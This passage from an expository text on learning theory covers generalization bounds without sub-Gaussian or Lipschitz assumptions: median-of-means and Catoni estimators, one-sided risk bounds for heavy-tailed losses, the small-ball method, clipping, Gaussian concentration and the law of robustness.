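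The later paper *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes the need for a bound on the gradients by measuring stability on average over the examples. The risks of the predictors that SGD produces during training then replace L, which gives faster rates when the best predictor has a low risk. The paper also extends the analysis to nonsmooth losses, including the hinge loss.

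## What fails without the conditions, and what can replace them

A guarantee proved under a sub-Gaussian or Lipschitz assumption may not need that assumption. Some guarantees are false without it, but others can be obtained under weaker conditions by using a different proof or a different learning method.

### The sample mean when only the variance is finite

Chebyshev's inequality puts the sample mean within s/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where s is the standard deviation. No bound for the sample mean that assumes only a finite variance can be much better. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that for every n and every δ up to about 0.37, there is a distribution whose sample mean errs by almost s/√(nδ) with probability at least δ. For Gaussian data, the error at the same confidence is at most s√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). At δ =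 0.001, the Chebyshev bound is about 32s/√n and the Gaussian bound is about 3.7s/√n.

Catoni's distribution takes only three values and, like the fire predictor's loss, is large only rarely. For n = 1,000, δ = 0.001 and s = 1, it equals 1,000 or −1,000 with a total probability of one in a million, and 0 otherwise. A sample of 1,000 contains a nonzero value with probability of about 0.001, and the sample mean is then off by 1. With Gaussian data, the error would be at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.999.

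This distribution changes with n and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the error of the sample mean becomes approximately Gaussian as n grows, by the central limit theorem. Catoni suggests this is one reason the problem went unnoticed. Catoni also shows that if the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) is bounded, the sample mean stays close to Gaussian behaviour until δ falls to about 1/n. Someone who estimates one mean at 95% confidence will therefore seldom notice the difference.

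The difference matters when a union bound covers many predictors, as in Catoni's example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets, so at a total failure probability of 0.05, the Gaussian factor is 8.2 and Chebyshev's is about 19 million.

In general, no mean estimator can avoid an error bound that grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that for δ between 2exp(−n/4) and 1/2, every estimator errs by more than s√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ on some distribution with standard deviation s. Several estimators achieve this rate, up to a constant, for every distribution with finite variance.

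### Median-of-means

The simplest of these is the *median-of-means*:

1. Split the n examples into k blocks of m = n/k examples each.
2. Compute the average of each block.
3. Return the median of the k averages.

The proof needs only Chebyshev's inequality and Hoeffding's bound. A block average has standard deviation s/√m, so by Chebyshev it misses the true mean by more than 2s/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the blocks do. Whether a block misses is a variable equal to 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies however heavy the tails of the data are, and the probability that half the blocks miss is at most exp(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(1/δ), the error is at most

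s√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

On Catoni's three-point distribution with δ = 0.001, this rule gives 56 blocks of about 18 examples. A single value of 1,000 changes only one block's average, so the median of the block averages stays at 0.

The constant of 32 is large, and Catoni's estimator has a smaller one. It solves an equation like the one that defines the sample mean, except that the influence of a faraway observation grows only logarithmically with its distance from the estimate. The table compares the factors that multiply s/√n for large n.

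| δ | Sample mean, finite variance | Sample mean, Gaussian data | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 3.7 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 5.3 | 21 | 5.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 31,600 | 6.4 | 26 | 6.5 |

The guarantee for median-of-means beats Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.006. Catoni's estimator is close to the Gaussian figure throughout, but in this form it requires the variance or a good upper bound on it. Median-of-means is also less accurate than the sample mean when the data are well behaved. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that, with a finite third moment and relatively few blocks, the variance of median-of-means in large samples is π/2 times that of the sample mean, so its typical error is about 25% larger.

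### Confidence levels and infinite variance

Both estimators depend on δ, through the number of blocks or the strength of the truncation, so someone who wants 99.9% confidence computes a different estimate from someone who wants 95%. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, distinguish such estimators from *multiple-δ* estimators, which achieve the sub-Gaussian rate over a range of confidence levels at once. They prefer multiple-δ estimators where available, because an estimator designed for a very small δ may be too pessimistic.

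Finite variance alone is not enough for a multiple-δ estimator. Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof with Poisson data, where the total count in the sample contains all the information about the mean. Suppose the total is c, a large number. If the expected total is also c, this outcome is ordinary, so an estimator that is accurate at moderate confidence must usually return a mean near c/n. If the expected total is 1, the outcome is extremely unlikely, but the estimator still gives the same answer because the total is the same. Although rare, this error is too frequent for the sub-Gaussian rate to hold at a much smaller δ. The smaller δ in their theorem is below exp(−1,500,000), so this version has little bearing on the levels people use. The obstacle goes away if the third moment is also finite, because a number of blocks proportional to √n then works for all δ down to about exp(−a√n),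 where a is a constant.

If the variance is infinite, even the best estimators converge more slowly. When only a moment of order p is finite, for some p between 1 and 2, Lugosi and Mendelson report that the error of median-of-means is of order (ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p), and that no estimator can improve on this rate for all such distributions. With p = 1.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite.

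*Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) extends median-of-means to a whole class of functions at once under the same moment condition, and applies the result to linear regression and to clustering with unbounded inputs. This approach requires minimising the median-of-means estimate of the risk, which is generally harder than minimising the average loss.

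Bounds on the expected generalization gap can also do without sub-Gaussian losses, at a higher price. The bound of Xu and Raginsky was σ√(2I(S; W)/n). Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$*, assume only a finite centred moment of order q between 1 and 2, and obtain

expected gap ≤ 2^(1/q) · M · V/n^(1−1/q).

Here M is the q-th root of the largest such moment in the class. V replaces mutual information and measures how far each output's probability given the sample departs from its overall probability. If a method returns each of a million predictors equally often, and the sample determines which one, then for q = 1.5, V is about 10,000, whereas the mutual information contributes a factor of only √(2 ln 10⁶), or 5.3. The heavy-tailed bound falls below M only after about 4 × 10¹² examples. The number of possible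 predictors enters this bound through a power instead of a logarithm, as it does with Chebyshev's inequality.

### Bounding the risk from above

The results so far control errors in both directions, but showing that a predictor is not much worse than it appears on the sample requires only an upper bound on its population risk. If the losses are nonnegative, the ordinary empirical risk provides such a bound with exponential confidence, even when the losses have heavy tails.

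The reason is that one example can raise the average loss without limit but can lower it only slightly, because no loss is below zero. A serious underestimate therefore requires many examples to be low together. The calculation takes three lines when the second moment of the loss is at most M. For every u ≥ 0, exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2. Setting u = λℓ, where ℓ is the loss and λ is positive, and averaging gives

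E exp(−λℓ) ≤ 1 − λEℓ + λ²M/2 ≤ exp(−λEℓ + λ²M/2).

Rearranging gives E exp(λ(Eℓ − ℓ)) ≤ exp(λ²M/2). This is the sub-Gaussian definition with √M in place of σ, but for only one sign of λ. The tail bound follows as before, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most √(2M ln(1/δ)/n).

For the fire predictor that loses 1,000 with probability one in a million, M is 1. Bounding its risk from above to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 600 examples, versus 27 million under the two-sided rule with the optimal sub-Gaussian constant. At δ = 0.0001, it takes about 1,840. Treating the losses as Gaussian at this δ in the earlier calculation led to twenty times the intended number of failures, but all of them were overestimates of the risk.

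Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, covers losses with infinite variance. If the p-th moment of the loss is at most M, for some p in (1, 2], the error term becomes

M^(1/p) · ((p/(p − 1)) · ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

With M = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.008 for p = 2 and 0.045 for p = 1.5. For a finite class, Aminian adds a union bound.

*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) extends the result to infinite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class has population risk at most its empirical risk plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus the error term above. McDiarmid's inequality gives this kind of bound for losses between 0 and 1, because replacing one example changes the largest gap between population and empirical risk by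 at most 1/n. For unbounded losses, replacing an example can reduce the largest gap by any amount, but can increase it by at most the old example's loss divided by n. This is the loss of the predictor with the largest gap after the replacement, and the other examples determine which predictor that is. It is therefore enough to bound the p-th moment of each predictor's loss, without bounding any moment of the largest loss in the class.

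Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, credit Vapnik with the first one-sided bounds for unbounded losses with finite moments, but they believe his proofs contain errors, and they supply new ones.

The moment bound is necessary. If a loss equals 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly have an average of 0. The theorem remains correct because M is then 10⁶ for p = 2, which makes the error term very large. Nonnegativity prevents individual examples from hiding a high risk, while the moment bound limits how much of the risk can come from events too rare to appear in the sample. The bound must hold for every predictor in the class and must come from outside the sample, since a sample of all zeros contains no evidence of the rare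 loss.

Eshima and colleagues also note that the moment bound does not make the Rademacher complexity small. For linear predictors, the contraction argument can make it small. If the fire classifier has weights of length at most 3 and feature vectors of root-mean-square length 20, its logistic loss is at most ln 2 plus 3 times the length of the feature vector x, so the root-mean-square loss is at most 60.7. At n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the complexity term is 0.38 and the error term 0.47, for a total of 0.85. This exceeds the loss of 0.69 that weights of zero guarantee, so the bound is useless at this sample size. At 10 million examples the total is 0.085, and the bound holds even if the features have an infinite third moment.

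Showing that ERM finds a good predictor requires more than an upper bound on risk. The empirical risk of the best predictor in the class must also not be much higher than its true risk, and a single large loss can make it so. But this condition involves only one fixed predictor, so Chebyshev's inequality suffices, and its 1/√δ appears once, without a factor for the size of the class.

### Squared loss and the small-ball method

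A one-sided bound can also be used in regression with squared loss. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions*, calls the usual assumptions of bounded labels and a Lipschitz loss among the more harmful in the literature. They exclude linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the labels and the slope of the squared loss are both unbounded.

Let f* be the predictor with the lowest population risk in a convex class, meaning a class that contains every weighted average of its members. Let e = y − f*(x) be its error, and for any other predictor f let h = f − f*. On one example, the squared loss of f minus that of f* is

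h(x)² − 2e·h(x).

ERM never returns a predictor for which the sample average of this difference is positive. Let r² be the population mean of h(x)². By convexity, the population mean of −2e·h(x) is at least zero. If the sample average of h(x)² is at least r²/2, and the sample average of e·h(x) differs from its population mean by less than r²/4, then the sample average of the difference is positive and ERM does not return f. If both conditions hold for every f farther than some distance from f*, ERM must return a predictor within that distance.

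The quadratic term needs only a lower bound. An example with a huge h(x)² makes f look worse than f*, which is the correct conclusion. In *Learning without Concentration* (2014), Mendelson argues that the standard approach of proving exponentially reliable bounds in both directions can never work with heavy tails, and replaces it with the *small-ball condition*. This requires constants u and q such that, for every difference h in the class,

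P(|h(x)| ≥ u·r) ≥ q.

Under this condition, two predictors that differ on average also differ noticeably on a sizable fraction of inputs. The number of examples with |h(x)| ≥ u·r is a sum of 0/1 variables, so it is at least qn/2 except with probability exp(−qn/8). The sample average of h(x)² is then at least qu²r²/2. The constant qu²/2 replaces the 1/2 above, and the requirement on the other term becomes correspondingly tighter. As with median-of-means, the proof counts events instead of averaging unbounded values.

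The small-ball condition can hold even for very heavy tails. Suppose a single feature x has a random sign and P(|x| > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. Its fourth moment is infinite, so the sample average of x² can be far above its mean of 3. But the average is never below 1, because |x| is always at least 1. Since the root mean square of x is √3, the small-ball condition holds for predictors linear in x with u = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 and q = 1.

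The method fails when predictors differ only on rare inputs. If f and f* agree on all but one input in a million, q cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, and the argument needs millions of examples. The method allows extreme values of h(x), but it does not cover classes in which rare inputs account for most of the difference between predictors.

The small-ball condition also does not help with the term e·h(x), which can be positive or negative. One very large label error can make a poor predictor fit the sample better than f*. Mendelson's results need only weak moment assumptions on the labels, but under those assumptions ERM cannot in general achieve the same confidence level as with Gaussian noise.

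### Heavy-tailed regression at the Gaussian rate

A different learning method can match the best known guarantees for Gaussian problems in heavy-tailed regression. In *Do We Really Need the Rademacher Complexities?*, Bartl and Mendelson (2026) prove this for squared loss and any closed convex class. They replace each difference between predictors with a Gaussian variable, keeping the variances and correlations the same. The expected maximum of these variables, over differences of limited size, determines the error bound. Two problems with the same variances and correlations therefore have the same upper bound on the number of examples required, even if their tails are very different.

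The theorem has three main conditions:

- For every difference between two predictors, and for every predictor's error, the fourth root of the fourth moment is at most a constant times the root mean square.
- The learner knows the root-mean-square distance between any two predictors to within a constant factor. In linear regression, a rough estimate of the covariance matrix of the features is enough.
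- The learner uses a special procedure instead of ERM.

The procedure builds on chaining, which earlier required sub-Gaussian increments between predictors. Averages of heavy-tailed variables lack this property, but median-of-means and similar estimators provide it for any variable with finite variance. Bartl and Mendelson therefore apply such an estimator to each link in the chain. They need the approximate distances to construct the covers before seeing any labels. The procedure first discards predictors with clearly excessive risk, then compares the rest in pairs and returns one that wins all its comparisons, with a small tolerance for predictors that are close together.

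The paper gives an example of linear regression with d features in which its theorem requires on the order of log d examples, while the previous best bound, based on Rademacher complexity, requires at least on the order of d^(1/4). It also states that ERM is far from optimal in heavy-tailed problems. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to learn at the Gaussian rate, but the procedure it uses is computationally infeasible. The fourth-moment condition excludes the feature with tail t⁻³. Predictors that differ on one input in a million satisfy the condition only with a constant of about 32, and the theorem's other constants depend on this one.

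### Learning without a Lipschitz loss

Lipschitz continuity is not necessary for uniform convergence. For example, suppose each classifier predicts a large fire whenever a single feature exceeds a threshold w. The zero-one loss jumps as w passes an example, so it is not Lipschitz in w. But n examples divide the thresholds into at most n + 1 groups, and thresholds in the same group make identical predictions on the sample. By symmetrization and a union bound over these groups, the expected largest gap between sample error and population error is at most 2√(2 ln(n + 1)/n), or about 0.03 at n = 100,000.

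Learning without the Lipschitz condition still requires some other restriction. The classifiers that predict the sign of sin(wx) also have one parameter, but if the features are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, then for any set of labels, some w fits them exactly. If coin tosses decide the labels and no feature repeats, ERM makes no errors on the sample but is wrong on half of all new examples.

### When a Lipschitz loss is not enough

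ERM can fail even when the loss is convex and Lipschitz on a bounded set. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed this in 2009 for *stochastic convex optimization*, the problem of minimising the expected value of a random convex function using a sample of such functions. Their example needed a dimension exponential in the sample size. In 2016, Vitaly Feldman found an example that needs a dimension only proportional to the sample size.

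Feldman's construction starts with a collection of unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. In d dimensions, such a collection can contain at least exp(d/16) vectors. Each example is a random subset V of the collection that includes each vector independently with probability 1/2. For parameters w in the unit ball, the loss is the larger of 1/2 and the maximum of v·w over v in V. This loss is convex, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and lies between 1/2 and 1.

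With d = 1,600 and n = 100, the collection has about 10⁴³ vectors. Each has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of appearing in none of the 100 subsets, so about 10¹³ of them are missing from the sample. Any missing vector w has an inner product of at most 1/2 with every vector in the sample, so its empirical risk is 1/2, the lowest possible. But a new example contains w with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1 rather than 1/2. The population risk of w is therefore 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the zero vector.

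SGD avoids this failure. For any convex loss with Lipschitz constant L on a ball of radius R, one pass of SGD over n examples has an expected population risk at most LR/√n above the minimum. The pass starts at the centre of the ball, uses step size R/(L√n), projects back into the ball when necessary, and averages the parameters at the end. With L = R = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 0.1, whereas the excess risk of ERM can be 0.25. Each step uses a fresh example, so the proof doesn't require comparing the empirical and population risks of a predictor that depends on the same data.

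In this example w = 0 also minimises the empirical risk, so ERM would succeed if it happened to choose that minimiser. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that adding a small term to the loss can make a bad minimiser the only one, and that a stronger penalty on the squared length of w makes ERM work by making it stable. This is consistent with the bound for strongly convex losses in the previous section.

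The covering bound is consistent with this because it grows with the dimension. The contraction argument gives a dimension-free bound only for losses that depend on w through a single linear score, so it doesn't cover Feldman's loss, which depends on the maximum of a huge number of scores.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff showed in 2023 that every version of ERM comes within ε of the lowest risk in the unit ball, with L = 1, given on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches Feldman's lower bound. Uniform convergence requires on the order of d/ε² examples, and SGD only 1/ε². For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, ERM needs 10⁸ examples, uniform convergence 10¹⁰ and SGD 10⁴.

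### Lipschitz losses and heavy-tailed labels

A Lipschitz loss can also compensate for heavy-tailed labels. Such labels give even the absolute loss heavy tails, but choosing between predictors requires only the difference between their losses, and a Lipschitz loss limits that difference whatever the label y is. For Huber loss with threshold κ, predictions a and b satisfy

|loss(a, y) − loss(b, y)| ≤ κ|a − b|.

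If the loss is κ-Lipschitz in the prediction and all predictions lie in an interval of width D, the difference between the losses of two predictions a and b lies in an interval of width 2κD. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is then sub-Gaussian with constant at most κD. For squared loss u²/2, the difference is (a − b)·((a + b)/2 − y). This is linear in y for fixed a ≠ b, so if y has heavy tails, the difference does too.

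The effect is large even when the predictor is a single constant. Suppose the labels are that constant plus symmetric noise whose size exceeds t with probability (1 + t)⁻¹·⁵, so its variance is infinite. ERM with squared loss returns the sample mean. With 10,000 labels, there is a 27% chance that at least one noise value exceeds 1,000 in size, which by itself moves the mean by more than 0.1. By symmetry, the other values fail to offset it at least half the time, so the estimate has at least a 13% chance of being off by 0.1 or more. ERM with Huber loss and κ = 1 limits the influence of each label to 1. By Hoeffding's bound, the probability of an equally large error is then at most about two in a billion. Clipping gradients during training limits the influence of individual examples in a similar way.

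When the noise is not symmetric, Huber and absolute loss do not generally target the mean. For a power law with tail t⁻¹·⁵ for t ≥ 1, the mean is 3, but the median, which minimises the expected absolute loss, is 1.59. Burnt areas are likely to be similarly skewed, so a forecaster who used these losses to estimate the expected total for a firefighting budget would underestimate it badly. Raising the Huber threshold κ with the sample size n reduces this bias, and Catoni likewise lets the truncation level depend on n. But κ is also the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so raising it weakens the protection against extreme labels.

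## Conditions that follow from how a problem or model is built

In some problems, a sub-Gaussian or Lipschitz condition follows from how people record the data, define the loss or build the model. Proving the condition then gives a value for its constant, which can be as small as 1/2 for a zero-one loss and extremely large for a deep network.

### Known ranges

A greyscale pixel takes values between 0 and 1, an exam score lies between 0 and 100, and a zero-one loss is 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, their sub-Gaussian constants are at most 0.5, 50 and 0.5 respectively, whatever their distributions.

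These constants can still be larger than necessary. With σ = 50, the rule n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ)/ε² requires about 18,400 exam scores to estimate the average to within one point at 95% confidence. Only 1,660 would be needed if the scores were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15.

Bernstein's inequality reduces this gap by using the variance as well as the range. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) uses a version for independent variables with variance at most v, none of which exceeds its mean by more than B. Their average exceeds its expected value by t with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2(v + Bt/3))). If a classifier errs on at most 1% of examples, the variance is below 0.01, and estimating its error rate to within 0.01 takes about 980 examples, compared with 18,400 under Hoeffding's bound.

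A known range for each coordinate does not guarantee a small sub-Gaussian constant for the whole vector. If an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, its projection onto the unit vector whose entries are all 1/28 can be anywhere from 0 to 28, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a constant of 14. Images that are all black or all white with equal probability attain this value. If the pixels were independent, the constant would be at most 0.5, but neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated.

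### What clipping costs

When a loss has no natural upper limit, *clipping* can impose one by replacing every value above a threshold M with M. If the loss is nonnegative, the clipped loss has a sub-Gaussian constant of at most M/2. But clipping also introduces a bias, because it lowers the mean by the integral of P(loss > t) over all t above M.

Raising the threshold M reduces the bias but increases the sampling error. The table shows the M that minimises their sum for two power-law losses, with n = 100,000 and 95% confidence.

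| Tail of the loss, for t ≥ 1 | True mean | Inequality | Best M | Sampling error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 1.5 | Hoeffding | 6.2 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| t⁻³ | 1.5 | Bernstein | 37 | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| t⁻¹·⁵ | 3 | Hoeffding | 38 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| t⁻¹·⁵ | 3 | Bernstein | 800 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Hoeffding's bound has to cover clipped losses that are often near M, so it works best with a low threshold. Bernstein's bound is tighter when large values are rare, which allows a much higher threshold and a smaller total error. For a loss with infinite variance, the error is still 0.17 after 100,000 examples.

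Choosing the best M requires knowing the tail, but the clipped values don't show how far the loss extends beyond M. For example, the fire predictor loses 1,000 with probability one in a million. Clipping at 1 reduces σ from about 190 to at most 1/2 and lowers the mean by only 0.001. If the rare loss were 1,000,000,000 instead, the clipped losses would be the same, but clipping would lower the mean by about 1,000.

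Clipping can also change which action has the highest mean reward, where a *reward* is a score to be maximized. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher mean reward, 2 compared with 1 for A. Clipping rewards to the interval from −1 to 1 lowers B's mean to 0.1 and leaves A's at 1, so a learner trained on the clipped rewards chooses A, the worse action, however much data it has.

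When labels have a known range, clipping predictions to that range never increases the squared error, because moving an out-of-range prediction to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to every possible label. Clipping also never increases the predictor's Lipschitz constant. If the range is −1 to 1, the squared error after clipping lies between 0 and 4, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 2.

### Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise

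Some unbounded quantities also have a provable sub-Gaussian constant. If X is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and f is any function with Lipschitz constant L, then f(X) is sub-Gaussian with constant at most L. This is *Gaussian concentration*, the theorem from Pisier mentioned earlier.

A short proof gives the slightly worse constant πL/2. Let Y be an independent copy of X, and consider the path X sin θ + Y cos θ, which runs from Y to X as θ goes from 0 to π/2. At every θ, the position and velocity are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The rate at which f changes along the path is the inner product of its gradient and the velocity. Given the position, this rate is Gaussian with standard deviation at most L, whatever the dimension of X. Since f(X) − f(Y) is π/2 times the average rate along the path, convexity of the exponential function bounds the moment-generating function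 of f(X) − f(Y) by that of a Gaussian with standard deviation πL/2. The moment-generating function of f(X) − Ef(X) is no larger.

The length of a standard Gaussian vector, for example, is a 1-Lipschitz function of its coordinates. In 10,000 dimensions, the length has a mean very close to 100 and differs from that mean by more than 5 with probability at most 0.000008. The sum of the coordinates, by contrast, has a Lipschitz constant of 100 and a standard deviation of exactly 100.

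A *generator* is a model that turns random noise into data such as images. Suppose a generator has Lipschitz constant K and takes standard Gaussian noise as input. Any L-Lipschitz measurement of its output, such as the average brightness of an image, is then an LK-Lipschitz function of the noise. By the Gaussian concentration theorem, the measurement is therefore sub-Gaussian with constant at most LK.

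A Lipschitz generator with Gaussian input therefore cannot produce heavy-tailed data, since each coordinate of its output is a 1-Lipschitz measurement. Jaini and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2020 for normalizing flows, which are invertible generators, and proposed using heavier-tailed input noise. How much this matters in practice depends on the Lipschitz constant K. A one-dimensional generator with K = 1,000 can exactly reproduce the power law with tail t⁻³ for values up to about 500. Draws from the power law exceed that level less than once in 100 million, so samples of ordinary size would not show the difference.

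### Isoperimetry

For data that do not come from a known generator, some theorems simply assume a similar concentration property. The version in Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, requires that for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f of the d input features and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − Ef(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

A distribution on ℝ^d satisfies *isoperimetry* with constant c if, for x drawn from it, every L-Lipschitz function f(x) is sub-Gaussian with constant L√(c/d), up to a constant factor. Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each coordinate and uniform distributions on spheres and on cubes of diameter 1 satisfy this condition with a c that does not grow with d.

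Isoperimetry is a stronger condition than sub-Gaussian inputs, because sub-Gaussianity restricts only linear functions of x. Suppose x has a uniformly random direction and a length of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The projection of x onto any unit vector has a sub-Gaussian constant of at most 1.5/√d. But the length is a 1-Lipschitz function of x that always differs from its mean by 0.5, so the isoperimetry constant c must be at least d/(8 ln 2), or about 141 for d = 784. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem still covers this example because it allows mixtures of a limited number of isoperimetric distributions.

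As Peter notes, applying a Lipschitz function to isoperimetric data preserves isoperimetry and multiplies c by the square of the function's Lipschitz constant. Images from a generator with Lipschitz constant K and standard Gaussian input are therefore isoperimetric with c = dK². The argument does not apply to photographs, and even for generated images, c is small only if K is close to 1/√d.

### The law of robustness

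Bubeck and Sellke use isoperimetry to show that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting them at all. Let v be the average variance of the label noise. Even the best predictor has a mean squared error of v on new examples, so a training error of v − ε means that the model has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every model in a class with p parameters that does this for n examples has a Lipschitz constant, as a function of its input, of at least order

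ε√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the *law of robustness*. It assumes that labels lie between −1 and 1, that the parameters have bounded size, and that predictions are Lipschitz in the parameters. A model with about n parameters can generally fit n labels, but keeping its Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof combines sub-Gaussian tails with a covering argument:

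1. If the training error is at most v − ε, the model's predictions must correlate with the label noise. With high probability, the average of noise times prediction over the sample is at least ε/4.
2. For one fixed L-Lipschitz function, isoperimetry keeps the predictions within about L/√d of their mean. The correlation with the noise is then sub-Gaussian with a constant of order L/√(nd), so it reaches ε/4 with probability at most about exp(−ε²nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
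3. A cover of the parameter space has a size whose logarithm is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. By the union bound, no L-Lipschitz function in the class fits the noise unless L² is at least of order ε²nd/p.

The rate is nearly the best possible. For inputs on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke fit every label by placing a smooth bump of matching height at each training point. The resulting function has a bounded Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives similar constructions with fewer parameters and larger Lipschitz constants.

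The theorem's numerical constants are much weaker than its rate. For n = p = 10 million, d = 1,000, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula √(nd/p) gives about 32, but the explicit version of the theorem in Peter guarantees a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.0025. Two inputs 1.4 apart with fitted labels of −1 and 1 already require a constant of at least about 1.4. The theorem is therefore informative about how size and smoothness scale, but not about any particular model of this size.

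Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They assume that the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, rather than 784 (the number of pixels in each image), and predict that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and continued to improve up to about 3 million.

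"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that a robust network for ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had. This prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. The paper cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give only 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. It argues that the scale of the data can make the relevant dimension larger than such estimates, but comparing the prediction with existing networks cannot confirm the law while the dimension is so uncertain.

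### Robustness without isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang object that real data might not satisfy isoperimetry. Verifying it for images would require a concentration bound for every Lipschitz function of an image, and Bubeck and Sellke support its use for real data only with examples of distributions that satisfy it. Wu and colleagues instead assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded set. An L-Lipschitz function on a set of diameter D has a range of at most LD, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a sub-Gaussian constant of LD/2. This constant lacks the factor 1/√d in the isoperimetric constant L√(c/d), so the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant weakens to √(n/p).

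A model that fits noisy labels at n points in a bounded d-dimensional set must also have a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. The points must have close neighbours, at distances of order n^(−1/d), and fitting different labels at neighbouring points requires a steep slope. For n = 10 million, n^(1/d) is 5 in 10 dimensions but only 1.02 in 784, so this bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d.

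Peter studies an intermediate assumption, under which Lipschitz functions have exponential rather than Gaussian tails. A vector of independent Laplace variables satisfies this assumption but not isoperimetry. The original rate √(nd/p) still holds if p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. But a smooth fit under the original law requires p to be near nd, which violates this bound whenever d is much larger than 61. For larger p, the guaranteed rate is n√d/p. Peter's counterexample shows that some loss in the rate is unavoidable, but the example is extreme. Its class has a single parameter, the logarithmic factor exceeds 200 million times n, and the dimension is exponential in that factor.

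The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column shows how many parameters each lower bound requires for a Lipschitz constant near 1 when n = 10 million and d = 1,000.

| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound on L | Parameters required |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 10 billion |
| Exponential concentration, large p | n√d/p | 300 million |
| Bounded set | √(n/p) | 10 million |

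A smaller number in this table means only that the weaker assumption cannot rule out so few parameters, not that so few are enough. Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a number of parameters proportional to n may suffice, and cite robust fits of ImageNet with 10 to 100 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke think good robust models for ImageNet are not yet achievable, so the two groups disagree about what counts as a robust fit and about the data.

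In 2021, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured the original form of the law of robustness, for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons. It states that fitting n random labels requires a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), however large the weights are. Bubeck and Sellke's covering argument needs bounded weights, and they show that the law fails for three-layer networks without this restriction.

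*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. The inputs must be Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane. Once neurons that share a hyperplane are combined, all the others are linear near a typical point on it, so they cannot cancel the bend. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function can change by at most 2L there, so every bend has limited strength. The proof can therefore cover the functions themselves, even though the original weights are unbounded. The full conjecture remains open for smooth activations.

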